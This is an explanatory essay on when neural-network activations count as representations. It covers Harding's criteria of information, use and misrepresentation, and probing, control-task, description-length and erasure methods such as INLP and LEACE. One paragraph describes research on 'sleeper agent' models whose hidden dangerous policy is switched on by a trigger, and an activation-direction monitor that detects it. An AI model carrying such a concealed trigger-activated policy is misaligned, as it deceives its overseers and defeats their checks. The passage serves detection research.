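# When a neural network's activations count as a representation: the tests of information, use and misrepresentation

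## What it means to say that a network represents something

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, a photograph or the record of a board game, into an output by computing a series of long lists of numbers. Each layer takes the previous layer's list, multiplies and adds using weights set during training, and passes on a new list. Anyone with a copy of the network can read all these numbers, but they aren't labeled. A reader can't tell just by looking at a list that begins 0.31, −1.20, 0.07 how it relates to the grammar of a sentence or the position of a piece on a board.

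Interpretability researchers usually explain how networks arrive at their outputs by saying what the networks represent. They report, for example, that a language model represents whether a noun is singular or plural, or that a network that plays a board game represents which squares hold a piece. Such claims are easy to make, because some pattern in a large network's activations will often correlate with some property of the input, but it is harder to say what would make them true. Philosophers were debating the same question about brains long before language models existed, and a proposal that grew out of their debate gives interpretability three tests: the activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

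### Two senses of the word

In machine learning, people mostly use "representation" loosely, for whatever numbers a hidden layer computes from an input. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, describes this as the least restrictive of three conceptions current in their fields. It holds that a state represents anything it statistically depends on, so a person's heart rate represents how excited she is, and causes represent their effects just as effects represent their causes. The reviewers don't treat this as a mistake. Someone who wants to know how far a layer compresses its input needs nothing stronger, and Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, likewise call the engineering usage well motivated.

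The notion of representation becomes difficult when it has to explain something. Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) gives a toy example. Suppose BERT, a language model from 2018, is trained further on sentences labelled "grammatical" or "ungrammatical", and then rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", which is grammatical. A researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. The sentence would then seem to have two verbs in a row, and the verdict would make sense.

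When BERT wrongly judges a sentence ungrammatical, one possible explanation is that it represented a noun as a verb. This explanation requires a state inside the network that stands for the word's part of speech, has the value "verb" when it should have "noun", and for that reason makes the output "ungrammatical" more likely. This is the explanatory sense of "representation", the one philosophers of cognitive science have in mind. It supports counterfactuals such as "had the network not represented the property, it would have failed at the task". The loose sense can't explain the error, because in that sense BERT's activations represent the sentence whatever numbers they contain, whether the verdict is right or wrong.

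Harding's other example is a hypothetical case of bias. Given a sentence saying that the doctor told the patient "she was unwell", GPT-3 identifies the patient as ill. If "she" is replaced with "he", it identifies the doctor. A natural hypothesis is that GPT-3 represents the doctor as male. Researchers who try to "de-bias" a model's internal states implicitly make a claim of this sort.

The argument doesn't depend on either story being true, and Harding expects real explanations to be much more complicated. But each story could be true or false, and nobody can find out which without an account of what it is to represent a part of speech. The account concerns components of a network, not what the network as a whole might believe. It is also compatible with the sceptical view that networks have no representations in the explanatory sense. On that view, one can describe a network's arithmetic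 and which outputs go with which inputs, but there is no true intermediate explanation in terms of nouns and verbs. A sceptic would still need a criterion for representation in order to show that nothing meets it.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, suspect that people who use the term loosely call activations representations because they presume that the activations function as representations in the strict sense. If so, a shift from one sense to the other is easy to miss, even for the person making it.

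### The setting

Harding's set-up is general enough to fit most networks. A system S takes an input s and produces an output S(s). A task D is a finite set of inputs together with a measure of how good an output is, for instance the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. Now cut the network at some layer. Everything before the cut is the upstream system, which turns s into an activation vector h(s), a list of d numbers. Everything after it is the downstream system, which computes S(s) from h(s). A language model handles text as a row of words or pieces of words, and there h(s) is usually the list of numbers at one layer and one position in the row. (The two-part picture is then a simplification, since the later layers also draw on the other positions.)

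The property in question is Z, which has a finite set of labels such as singular and plural. Each input has a true label distribution p_Z(s), which in most cases simply gives probability 1 to the correct label. Run the network on every input in D, collect the vectors, and the result is the pattern of activations:

h(D) = {h(s) | s ∈ D}

In the "waltzes" case, D is the set of test sentences, and an output is better the more probability it gives to the correct verdict. Z is part of speech, and p_Z(s) gives all the probability to "noun". The vector h(s) might be the one at the position of "waltzes" in any of BERT's layers. The hypothesis doesn't specify a layer, so the researcher has to try each one.

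Because a network is a program, researchers can also halt it partway, change h(s) and let the remaining layers compute as usual. Such a change is called an intervention. An ablation removes the information h(s) carries about Z, ideally without disturbing anything else. Patching, or interchange intervention, replaces all or part of h(s) with what the network computes on a different input. For example, researchers can copy the vector from a run on "the dogs" and insert it while the network processes "the dog". If the network then continues with "bark" instead of "barks", something in the copied vector affected the verb form. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, note that patching uses only values that the network reaches on actual inputs, while an arbitrary edit may not.

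### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal state that does the representing, from its content, which is what that state conveys about the input. On a paper map, the lines are the vehicle and the layout of the land is the content. Interpretability researchers often use the word "feature" for both. A forum post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collects examples from a well-known 2020 paper on image classifiers by Olah and colleagues. The paper describes features in one place as things that weights connect, which makes them parts of the network, and in another as things like the heads of dogs, which makes them parts of the picture.

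Confusing a representation's content with its vehicle hides the fact that they raise separate questions. Whether a vision model represents dogs or merely fluffy-looking things is a question about content. Whether it does so in a single neuron or in some combination of many neurons in a particular layer is a question about the vehicle, and answering either question doesn't answer the other. Vehicles and contents also don't always match one to one. The same activations can carry information about whether a noun is singular or plural and about the structure of the whole sentence, so an experimenter who changes them to alter one kind of information may damage the other without noticing.

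Harding argues that the primary vehicle is the whole pattern h(D) rather than the single vector h(s), because a single message is informative only relative to a way of decoding it. A harbour master who sees a ship fly a red flag learns something only if he knows which flag it would have flown in other circumstances. Mutual information is similar. It measures how much learning the value of one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and learning the value of a quantity that has only one possible value reduces no uncertainty. A single activation vector, considered alone, therefore has zero mutual information with every property.

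Suppose the first number in a network's activation vector is positive for plural nouns and negative for singular ones. A vector that begins with 0.31 then stands for "plural", but the same vector would stand for "singular" in a network with the signs reversed. This difference comes entirely from the other vectors and how the later layers respond to them. We can therefore say what h(s) conveys about Z only relative to h(D) and some way of decoding it. In practice, researchers decode with a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict Z from activation vectors.

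This makes vehicles rather abstract. Geiger and colleagues take up an older suggestion by the philosopher Nicholas Shea that a vehicle is something like a set of points in the space of possible activations, and they stress that vehicles are generally not neurons, or even groups of neurons. In the toy network, every point with a positive first coordinate belongs to the region for "plural".

Most interpretability work adds an assumption about the shape of these regions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode properties in directions or linear subspaces of activation space, so that a weighted sum of the numbers in h(s) is enough to read a property off. The idea goes back to the connectionist research of the 1980s. One reason for it is that the next layer can easily compute a weighted sum, whereas information in other forms can be hard to use. Baker and colleagues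 point out that the signal leaving the retina contains enough to identify an object, but that using this information takes much further processing. Geiger and colleagues list linear readings of sentiment, arithmetic, factual recall and syntax, among others, but note that all these studies assumed linearity in their search. Csordás and colleagues found a non-linear scheme in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols, where the direction of a vector stored the symbol and its order of magnitude stored the symbol's place in the sequence. In 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no example in a pretrained large language model of a causal variable with a non-linear representation. That is decent support for a working assumption, but methods that look only for linear representations are poorly suited to finding non-linear ones.

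### The three criteria

Harding proposes that a pattern of activations h(D) represents a property Z if three criteria hold:

- Information: h(D) bears information about Z.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform task D.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for a vector h(s) to misrepresent Z for some input s in D.

The Information and Use tests apply to the pattern, and the Misrepresentation test applies to a single vector. This fits the argument about vehicles, because information exists only across many inputs and an error happens on a particular one.

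A test of information alone brings back something close to the loose sense of representation. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes that a system can have high mutual information with a variable without having any state that represents it, in the sense of playing a role that depends on the state's content. Requiring that the network also use the information closes that gap and lets us begin to explain why the network succeeds at its task, but explaining its failures requires something more. Baker and colleagues describe two people, one of whom wears prism glasses that flip the image entering her eyes, so that at first she reaches left for things on her right. Her visual states depend on the scene as reliably as the other person's and carry the same amount of information about it, so information alone gives no grounds for saying that she misrepresents where things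 are.

Harding aims to turn conditions that philosophers of cognitive science already widely endorse into ones an experimenter can check. Fred Dretske distinguished natural information from representation. One thing carries natural information about another whenever the two vary together in a lawful way, but representation requires a state with a content-bearing role in a system's processing. On his account, as Landau and Keren summarise it, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A state can have a function and fail to perform it, so error is possible. Ruth Millikan emphasised the consumers of a representation, the parts of the system that act on it, and grounded the function in an evolutionary history of successful use.

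The closest model for the criteria is Shea's "varitel semantics". On this theory, a component represents a property when it carries correlational information about that property and the information helps explain how the system performs a "task function". A task function is a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised, so a network can qualify through training alone. Shea describes the wider family of theories as positing internal entities that stand in exploitable relations to the world and interact in internal processes to carry out some task.

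Harding's D takes the place of Shea's task function. Her first caveat is that a claim about representation is relative to a task. She stipulates D rather than reading the task off the training objective, because a modern language model goes through several stages of training with different objectives, and users then set it tasks in the prompt that no stage optimised for. The choice of D can affect the result, because information that is unused in one task may be used in another. In an example from Baker and colleagues, the texture of a maze's walls is useless to a rat until its task becomes finding a place to climb out.

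Stipulating the task also lets Harding avoid the grounding problem, the dispute over whether language models' internal states mean anything independently of human interpreters. She sets it aside because solving it would not remove the need for the tests. We could know that a model can represent the world without knowing which features of the world it represents.

Harding also declines to call the criteria necessary and sufficient conditions. She treats them as building blocks that different theories will complete in different ways. Some philosophers, for example, deny that a state misrepresents when the mechanism that produced it worked properly and only the environment was unfavorable. She does allow practitioners to treat the criteria as crudely necessary and sufficient in a wide range of experiments. But Williams and colleagues point to a rival family of theories on which content depends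 on structural correspondence, like that between a map's layout and a territory, rather than on information. A defender of such a theory has no obvious reason to start with the Information criterion.

Evidence that a network represents a property also comes in degrees. Taken literally, the tests require checking every plausible way of decoding the property and every other property that an intervention might disturb, which no laboratory can do. Experiments approximate this ideal more or less closely in several ways. According to Harding, how close they must come before we can speak of a representation depends on the purpose of the explanation.

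Other papers that adopt the criteria tend to omit the caveats. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, paraphrase all three criteria and conclude that a pattern of activations which satisfies them "can be called a representation", treating them as sufficient without further comment. They also change the Misrepresentation criterion, asking whether patching information about Z into the activations for an input can make the model more likely to mistake that input for one that has the property. A positive result shows that the network will act on a false value inserted by an experimenter, but the explanation of the "waltzes" error also requires BERT to have arrived at the false value without intervention.

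## Information: testing whether the activations carry the property

Information is the easiest of Harding's three criteria to test experimentally, and researchers had been running such experiments for years before she wrote. They train a probe to predict the property from the network's activations, then check whether it succeeds on inputs that weren't in its training data. Probes succeed in almost every case, so it is hard to decide what a success means.

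### Training a probe

Suppose the property Z is whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. A researcher collects sentences and labels each one. She runs each sentence s through the network and stores its activation vector h(s) from one layer and position. She then trains the probe on some of the labelled vectors and tests it on the rest, keeping the network's weights fixed throughout. The probe's output, g_Z(h(s)), gives a probability for each label.

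The simplest probe is linear. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in h(s) for each label and converts the sums into probabilities. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with hidden layers, is more powerful. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss for both kinds of probe. When an input has a single correct label, this loss is −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave to that label. The loss is 0.15 bits for a probability of 0.9, 1 bit for 0.5 and 3.3 bits for 0.1.

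Harding calls a probe successful if its average loss on the test data is below some threshold, and she says h(D) bears information about Z if and only if researchers can find a successful probe. The test data matters because a probe that had only memorized its training examples would do badly on it. Shea requires the correlation between a state and a property to hold for a reason and not by coincidence, and Harding argues that success on unseen vectors indicates such a correlation.

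### From the probe's loss to mutual information

The threshold can look arbitrary, but the loss has a precise connection to the amount of information in the activations. The entropy of the property, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), measures how uncertain we are about the label before looking at anything. The conditional entropy H(Z|h) is the average uncertainty left once we know the activation vector. Mutual information is the difference:

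I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h)

Computing H(Z|h) directly would require the true probability of each label given each vector, which nobody has. The probe supplies estimates of those probabilities. Write p(z|h) for the true ones and g(z|h) for the probe's. The probe's expected loss on a given vector then splits into two terms:

−Σ p(z|h) log₂ g(z|h) = −Σ p(z|h) log₂ p(z|h) + Σ p(z|h) log₂ [p(z|h) / g(z|h)]

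The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain even for someone who knew the true probabilities, and its average over all vectors is H(Z|h). The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a penalty for the gap between the probe's probabilities and the true ones, and it is never negative. So the expected loss can't be smaller than H(Z|h), and

I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − expected loss

Harding takes this bound from Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. If half the subjects are singular and half plural, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about number. If 90% of the subjects are singular, H(Z) is only 0.47 bits, and the same loss guarantees only 0.27 bits. A threshold on the loss therefore means little without the entropy of the labels. (In practice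 researchers estimate the expected loss from a finite test set, so the bound inherits the sampling error.)

A high probe loss doesn't show that the information is absent, because the probe may have been too weak, or trained on too few examples, to find it.

### The information in a single vector

A single vector has no mutual information with Z on its own, but Harding still wants to say how much one vector conveys, because the later tests intervene on one vector at a time. She defines the amount relative to a probe, as the negative entropy of the probe's prediction:

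−H(g_Z(h(s)))

With two labels, this ranges from −1, when the probe gives each label a probability of one half, to 0, when it gives one label a probability of 1. The formula doesn't include the true label, so a probe that gives "plural" a probability of 0.99 scores −0.08, close to the maximum, whether the subject is plural or singular.

Harding's third criterion, misrepresentation, requires counting a confident mistake as high information. Suppose the probe gives 0.99 to the correct label for 99 sentences out of 100 and 0.99 to the wrong label for the last one. The loss on that last sentence is 6.6 bits, but the average loss over the hundred sentences is only 0.08 bits, so for balanced labels the pattern carries at least 0.92 bits about number. The vector for the misclassified sentence belongs to an informative pattern and points clearly to the wrong label. A vector that misrepresents the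 subject's number would look like this, whereas one from a network that doesn't encode number would give a probability near one half. The probe's output doesn't establish whether this vector does misrepresent number, because that depends on how the rest of the network responds to it.

### Why probes find almost everything

A network's layers can keep or lose information about Z, but they can't add any that was missing from the input. In practice they lose little. If the whole sentence can be reconstructed from h(s), then h(s) determines every property that the sentence determines. For example, if Z is whether the subject is plural and the sentence determines this, then H(Z|h) is zero and I(Z;h) is as high as it can be. The same is true if Z is the number of vowels in the sentence, and the raw text has just as much information about either property as h(s) does. In that case, high mutual information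 doesn't show that the network has done anything with the property.

Powerful probes have this problem. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task on a lossless encoding. They tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model with one layer of word vectors and two upper layers that take context into account. A probe with one hidden layer, trained on the second upper layer, identified the correct part of speech for 97.0% of words. When they replaced both upper layers with untrained ones, the same kind of probe scored 97.1%.

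### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. For each property, they construct a control task that has the same inputs and set of labels but assigns the labels arbitrarily. In the part-of-speech version, they assign each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, with probabilities matched to the tags' real frequencies. The word keeps that tag in every sentence, so "dog" might always be labelled a preposition. A probe can do well only by recognising the word from its vector and memorising its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

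On ELMo's first context layer, a linear probe reached 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was thus much better at memorising the random tags, with almost no gain on the real ones. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the probe during training and was then the most popular way of restraining probes, didn't reliably improve selectivity. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points.

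The larger probe often labelled singular names that end in -s, such as "Dataproducts", as plural proper nouns. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected the plural-looking ending and the proper noun separately, then combined them. If so, the probe was working out a property itself instead of reading one that the network had already computed. But simple probes can miss information. On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, probes with hidden layers stayed more accurate than the simplest one, which suggests that some of the syntactic information isn't available in a simple form.

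Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first context layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). This may be because the word's identity is easier to recover from the first layer, and the probe uses it as a shortcut to the part of speech.

Pimentel and colleagues soon objected that control tasks are too unlike language to be a good baseline, though they agree that probing needs one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the best model for the task memorises each word's tag and guesses the most common tag for unfamiliar words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. It scored 74.48% on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on the real ones. This made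 it the worst of the compared probes by selectivity, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that activations can't encode a random labelling, so that any success on one must be due to the probe.

That assumption fails if information means mutual information. A random tag is a function of the word, so a vector from which the word can be recovered carries all the information about the tag. The real task and the control task therefore differ in how hard the information is to extract, not in whether it is present.

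### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure that work directly. Suppose Alice has all the activation vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both already had the same trained probe, the number of bits needed would be the sum of −log₂ p(label | vector) over all the examples, which is the probe's total loss. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so Alice needs extra bits to convey it. A probe that memorises thousands of arbitrary tags takes many bits to send.

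They compute the message's length in two ways. In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly, using fewer bits for weights that needn't be precise. The total length is KL(β‖α) plus the expected loss, where α is a distribution over weights that she and the receiver agreed on beforehand and β is the distribution after training. In the online code, Alice sends only labels. She sends a small first block at log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels. She and the receiver then train identical probes on that block, Alice uses hers to compress the next block, and they repeat this with growing blocks until she has sent all the labels. If a few examples are enough to learn the rule, most of the labels will take few bits to send.

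Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with a probe that had two hidden layers. Code lengths here are for the variational code, in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

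At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, because layer 0 has no access to context. A random tag depends on the word alone, while the real tag of "love" depends on the sentence. Accuracy therefore wrongly suggests that the word vectors encode the random tags better than grammar. The code for the random tags is over 60% longer, because the probe has to be much more complex to predict them. The variational method also prunes unnecessary units from the probe, and at layer 0 it left 33 and 49 units in the last two layers for real tags, against 214 and 137 for random ones. Over ten different probe designs at this layer, accuracy favoured the random tags eight times and code length never did.

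Code length also separates trained networks from untrained ones better than accuracy does, though not perfectly. For parts of speech at layer 1, accuracy was 97.8% with the trained network and 95.7% with random weights above the word vectors, while the variational code lengths were 209 thousand and 273 thousand bits. Voita and Titov describe the trained network's codes as shorter, which is true of all their results except one. For coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing) at layer 2, the variational code was slightly longer for the trained network, at 56.8 thousand bits against 54.3 thousand. The online code for the same task and layer was shorter for the trained network.

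### Usable information

Description length keeps mutual information as an upper limit, since no code can compress the labels by more than I(Z;h) allows, but it also takes into account the effort needed to decode them. The other option is to redefine information. In 2020 Xu and colleagues introduced "usable information", which Harding describes as mutual information relative to a "predictive family" of decoders. In effect, it replaces H(Z|h) with the lowest expected loss that any probe in the family can reach.

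A small example shows how mutual information and usable information differ. Let the first two numbers in h(s) each be +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally likely, and let the subject be plural exactly when the two have the same sign. The vector determines the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But a weighted sum of the two numbers doesn't help a linear probe predict the label, so the usable information relative to linear probes is zero. If the next layer multiplies the two numbers, the product is +1 for plural and −1 for singular, and a linear probe can read off the full bit. Usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit between the layers, while mutual information stays the same. This is how a later layer can make a property easier to read even though it can't contain more information about it, as with Baker and colleagues' signal from the retina.

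It also explains why researchers restrict their probes, which makes sense when the question is how accessible the information is. If they wanted to know I(Z;h) itself, restricting probes would be a mistake, because the strongest available probe would have the lowest loss and so give the tightest bound. The drawback is that the answer depends on the probe family, which the researcher has to choose.

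Harding distinguishes two reasons for choosing a restricted family of probes. One is to approximate how the rest of the network might extract the property, which matters for the test of use. The other is to choose layers for more demanding experiments. Powerful probes succeed in many layers, but weaker ones often succeed only in a run of intermediate layers, which makes those layers good candidates. A low-rank linear probe can help find them even if the network extracts the property non-linearly.

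### Current practice

These methods date from 2019 and 2020, and the disputes about them were never resolved. Researchers kept most of the tools but lowered their expectations of what probing can establish. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still advise reporting a control-task baseline and using the least expressive probe that will do. They also recommend comparing with random representations, considering description length, checking whether results hold across random seeds and data splits, and looking at the trend over layers as well as the best score. They urge caution when a linear probe fails and an MLP succeeds. Description-length probes also remain in use, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

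According to the survey by Barez and colleagues, a successful probe supports the claim that the property is decodable, but a poor score doesn't show that the property is absent, and neither result shows what the network uses. They recommend probes mainly for generating hypotheses to test with interventions, and they don't count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability. They list comparing the strength of encoding across layers as an appropriate use, but accuracy alone is a poor basis for that comparison, given what Hewitt and Liang found in ELMo.

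Decodability is enough for some purposes, such as monitoring. The survey describes 2024 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models with a hidden dangerous policy that a trigger switches on, such as a prompt indicating that the year is 2024. They averaged a model's activations for a question about whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and used the difference as a direction. Projecting new activations onto this direction separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random triggered input would score higher than a random ordinary one more than 99% of the time. A monitor based on this direction can raise an alarm whether or not the network computes anything from it.

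### Information that does nothing

An explanation of the network's behaviour needs more, and a very small network is enough to show why. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, construct one that adds three digits i, j and k. It has three hidden units:

- The first computes i + j.
- The second computes i + j + k.
- The third computes k.

The output is a weighted sum of the three hidden units, with weights 0, 1 and 0. For the input (1, 2, 3), the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 0·3 + 1·6 + 0·3 = 6.

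Someone who knows only that the network adds correctly might guess that it adds the first two digits and then the third, as a person would. Probes would seem to confirm this. The first unit gives i + j without error, and the third gives k. If all digits are equally likely, i + j has an entropy of about 4 bits, and the first unit carries all of them. The probe only needs to copy its input, so limiting its complexity or penalizing its description length would not rule it out.

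But the guess is false. Changing the first unit from 3 to 100 leaves the output at 6, because that unit's weight is zero. Changing the third unit has no effect either, for the same reason. The output comes entirely from the second unit, which adds all three digits in one step without using the intermediate sum.

Geiger and colleagues designed this network to illustrate the point, but they found a similar gap in BERT after training it to judge the logical relation between pairs of sentences about topics such as bakers and bread. They probed for the relation between the two sentences' object noun phrases, which helps to determine the answer. Linear probes could decode it at nearly every location they tried. Subtracting the control probes' scores to measure selectivity didn't narrow down these locations, because there were so many different phrases that the control probes scored near chance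 everywhere. (For words like "every" and "no", there were so few that the control probes could easily memorise them, and selectivity was near zero.) When they swapped activations between inputs, only a few of the locations where the relation could be decoded affected the output as expected if the network used the relation there.

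## Use: removing the information and measuring the damage

Overwriting a unit in the three-digit adder shows whether the network uses that unit. Harding's second criterion, Use, extends this experiment to any property. The experimenter removes the information that the activations carry about the property, leaves everything else in them unchanged, and checks whether the network gets worse at its task.

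This is easy in the adder because one unit holds one quantity. In a language model, the numbers in an activation vector h(s) carry information about many properties at once, and deleting them all would ruin the output whichever properties the network relied on. The test therefore needs an edit that reduces the information about one property and leaves the rest intact. Harding writes this edit as a function a that takes h(s) and returns another vector of the same length, a(h(s)).

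### Stand-ins for the rest of the network

How much information a vector carries depends on the decoder, and the decoder that matters for this test is the downstream system. Real networks use the same operations to handle many properties together. If the downstream system instead began with a probe for number and passed the probe's prediction to later steps, we could simply edit that prediction.

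Harding's solution is to let probes stand in for the downstream system. She calls a probe a proxy if it is a plausible model of how the downstream system might decode the property, and she considers only proxies that predict the property successfully. She suggests two limits on what is plausible:

- Linearity: the proxy is a linear probe.
- Size: no smaller probe of the same kind predicts the property at least as well.

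Both limits are provisional. The linear limit makes obvious sense if the downstream system is linear. Otherwise, it rests on the evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. The size limit follows the common preference for simple probes. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks are also relevant, because a probe that can memorise arbitrary tags is a poor model of a downstream system that presumably doesn't decode by memorising. Harding considers it an open problem exactly which proxies belong in the set.

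### The ablate and control conditions

An intervention meets the ablate condition for a property Z if it makes every successful proxy less certain:

H(g_Z(a(h(s)))) > H(g_Z(h(s)))

g_Z is a proxy, and H is the entropy of its prediction. Suppose a proxy gives "singular" a probability of 0.99, so the entropy is 0.08 bits. An edit that lowers the probability to 0.9 raises the entropy to 0.47 bits, which is enough to meet the condition for that proxy. If an edit instead makes the proxy give "plural" a probability of 0.99, the vector indicates the wrong label but is as informative as before. The entropy is still 0.08 bits, so the edit doesn't meet the condition.

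The condition covers every proxy because an edit might disrupt one proxy's predictions and leave another's unchanged. If the downstream system decodes number the way the unaffected proxy does, the output won't get worse, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use number. Harding proposes approximating the condition by training several plausible probes and treating them as a sample. She also mentions a technique from Tucker and colleagues, who zero out random parts of the activation vector while training a probe so that it learns to use all the places where the vector encodes the property.

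The control condition protects the other properties. For each property Y other than Z, and each successful proxy g_Y, the prediction should barely move:

D_KL(g_Y(h(s)) ‖ g_Y(a(h(s)))) ≈ 0

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the bound on mutual information used to measure the gap between a probe's probabilities and the true ones. Here it measures how much a proxy's predictions change after the edit, and it is zero if they stay the same. If a proxy for tense gives "past" a probability of 0.9 before the edit, the divergence is 0.05 bits if that probability falls to 0.8 and 0.53 bits if it falls to 0.5.

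Harding illustrates the need for this condition with BERT filling the gap in "The man with the children [MASK] at us". BERT correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". A researcher edits the vector to remove information about whether the nouns are singular or plural, and BERT then gives the two forms about the same probability. This doesn't prove that BERT was using that information, because the edit may also have scrambled information about the sentence's grammatical structure. If so, BERT could be failing because it can no longer identify which noun is the subject.

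Harding argues for checking a long list of other properties, since extra probes take little effort and a redundant one does no harm. To account for properties that nobody listed, she suggests choosing the smallest edit that meets the ablate condition. Some pairs of properties may be so closely correlated in the training data that no edit can separate them. In that case, she says, there may be no fact about which of the two the activations represent.

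### What counts as damage

An intervention that meets both conditions is a true ablation. The network uses the information about Z on an input if a true ablation makes its output worse "in an expected way". That phrase came out of peer review, where a referee asked Harding to consider a model that continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. If the model uses grammatical number, removing the information should bring the two close to 50% each. If the model instead moves to 99% "was" and 1% "were", its output may be worse, but this is no evidence that it was using number, because the verb is still singular and only the tense has changed.

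English past-tense verbs such as "walked" can serve as a control because they have the same form in the singular and the plural. Removing information about grammatical number shouldn't make them harder to predict. If it does, the edit has probably damaged something else as well. Testing on inputs that the network gets right also helps, because it is unclear how much worse an already wrong output should become.

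### Iterative null space projection

Many experiments approximate a true ablation with iterative null space projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed to stop classifiers from relying on attributes such as gender. It starts by training a linear probe with a weight matrix W, which classifies a vector h by the product Wh. The null space of W is the set of vectors x for which Wx = 0, and on those vectors the probe has nothing to go on. INLP replaces each h with the nearest vector in the null space. For a property with two labels, W is a single row of weights w, and if w has length 1 the projection is

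Ph = h − (w · h)w

Suppose a probe for grammatical number works on vectors of two numbers and has w = (0.6, 0.8). For h = (2, 1), the probe's score is 0.6·2 + 0.8·1 = 2, which means "plural". The projection subtracts 2w = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The score is now 0.6·0.8 − 0.8·0.6 = 0, halfway between the labels.

One projection is rarely enough in a real network, because other directions also partly separate plural from singular. INLP therefore trains a new probe on the projected vectors, projects again, and repeats until no linear probe can beat guessing the most common label. Each round removes one dimension if the property has two labels, and about one dimension per label if it has more.

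The example also shows why Harding sees no reason to expect INLP to meet the control condition. Suppose the downstream system reads tense from the vector's second entry, with positive for past and negative for present. Removing grammatical number changes that entry from 1 to −0.6, so the reading changes from past to present. INLP leaves a reading unchanged only if its weights are at right angles to w. A probe with weights (0.8, −0.6) scores 1 both before and after. Harding says the problem arises when the two probes' weights span a common direction, but any angle other than a right angle is enough. She also considers INLP stronger than necessary, since it drives the probe to equal probabilities when the ablate condition requires only some increase in uncertainty.

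### Erasure in one step

*LEACE* (2023), short for "least-squares concept erasure", replaces this round-by-round search with a formula. It proves that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess if and only if every label's activation vectors have the same average. Equal averages are sufficient because a linear probe's score is a weighted sum, so its average score on plural sentences is its score on the average plural vector. If the average plural and singular vectors are the same, every linear probe gives the two groups the same average score, and such a probe can't beat a constant guess under cross-entropy or any other convex loss.

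To erase a property linearly, then, it is enough to make the averages equal. LEACE does this with the smallest possible mean squared change to the vectors. For a property with two labels, its formula reduces to

a(h) = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where δ is the average plural vector minus the average singular one, μ is the average of all vectors, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. The fraction estimates how far h lies from the overall average in the plural direction, in units of δ, and the formula subtracts that many copies of δ. It changes the vectors along one direction only, however many rounds INLP would have needed.

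Mean projection, an older and simpler method, also uses the averages but doesn't adjust for correlations between activations. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared it with INLP for removing gender information from word vectors. One projection prevented linear probes from detecting gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and it changed the similarities between other words less.

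### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to test what BERT relies on when it predicts words. They removed one grammatical property at a time from the vectors of BERT's last layer, passed the edited vectors to the part of the network that chooses a word, and measured its accuracy. Since any large edit might lower accuracy, they also removed the same number of random directions as a baseline.

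In their first experiment the word to be predicted was visible in the input, and BERT's accuracy without any edit was 94%:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Share of most common label | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
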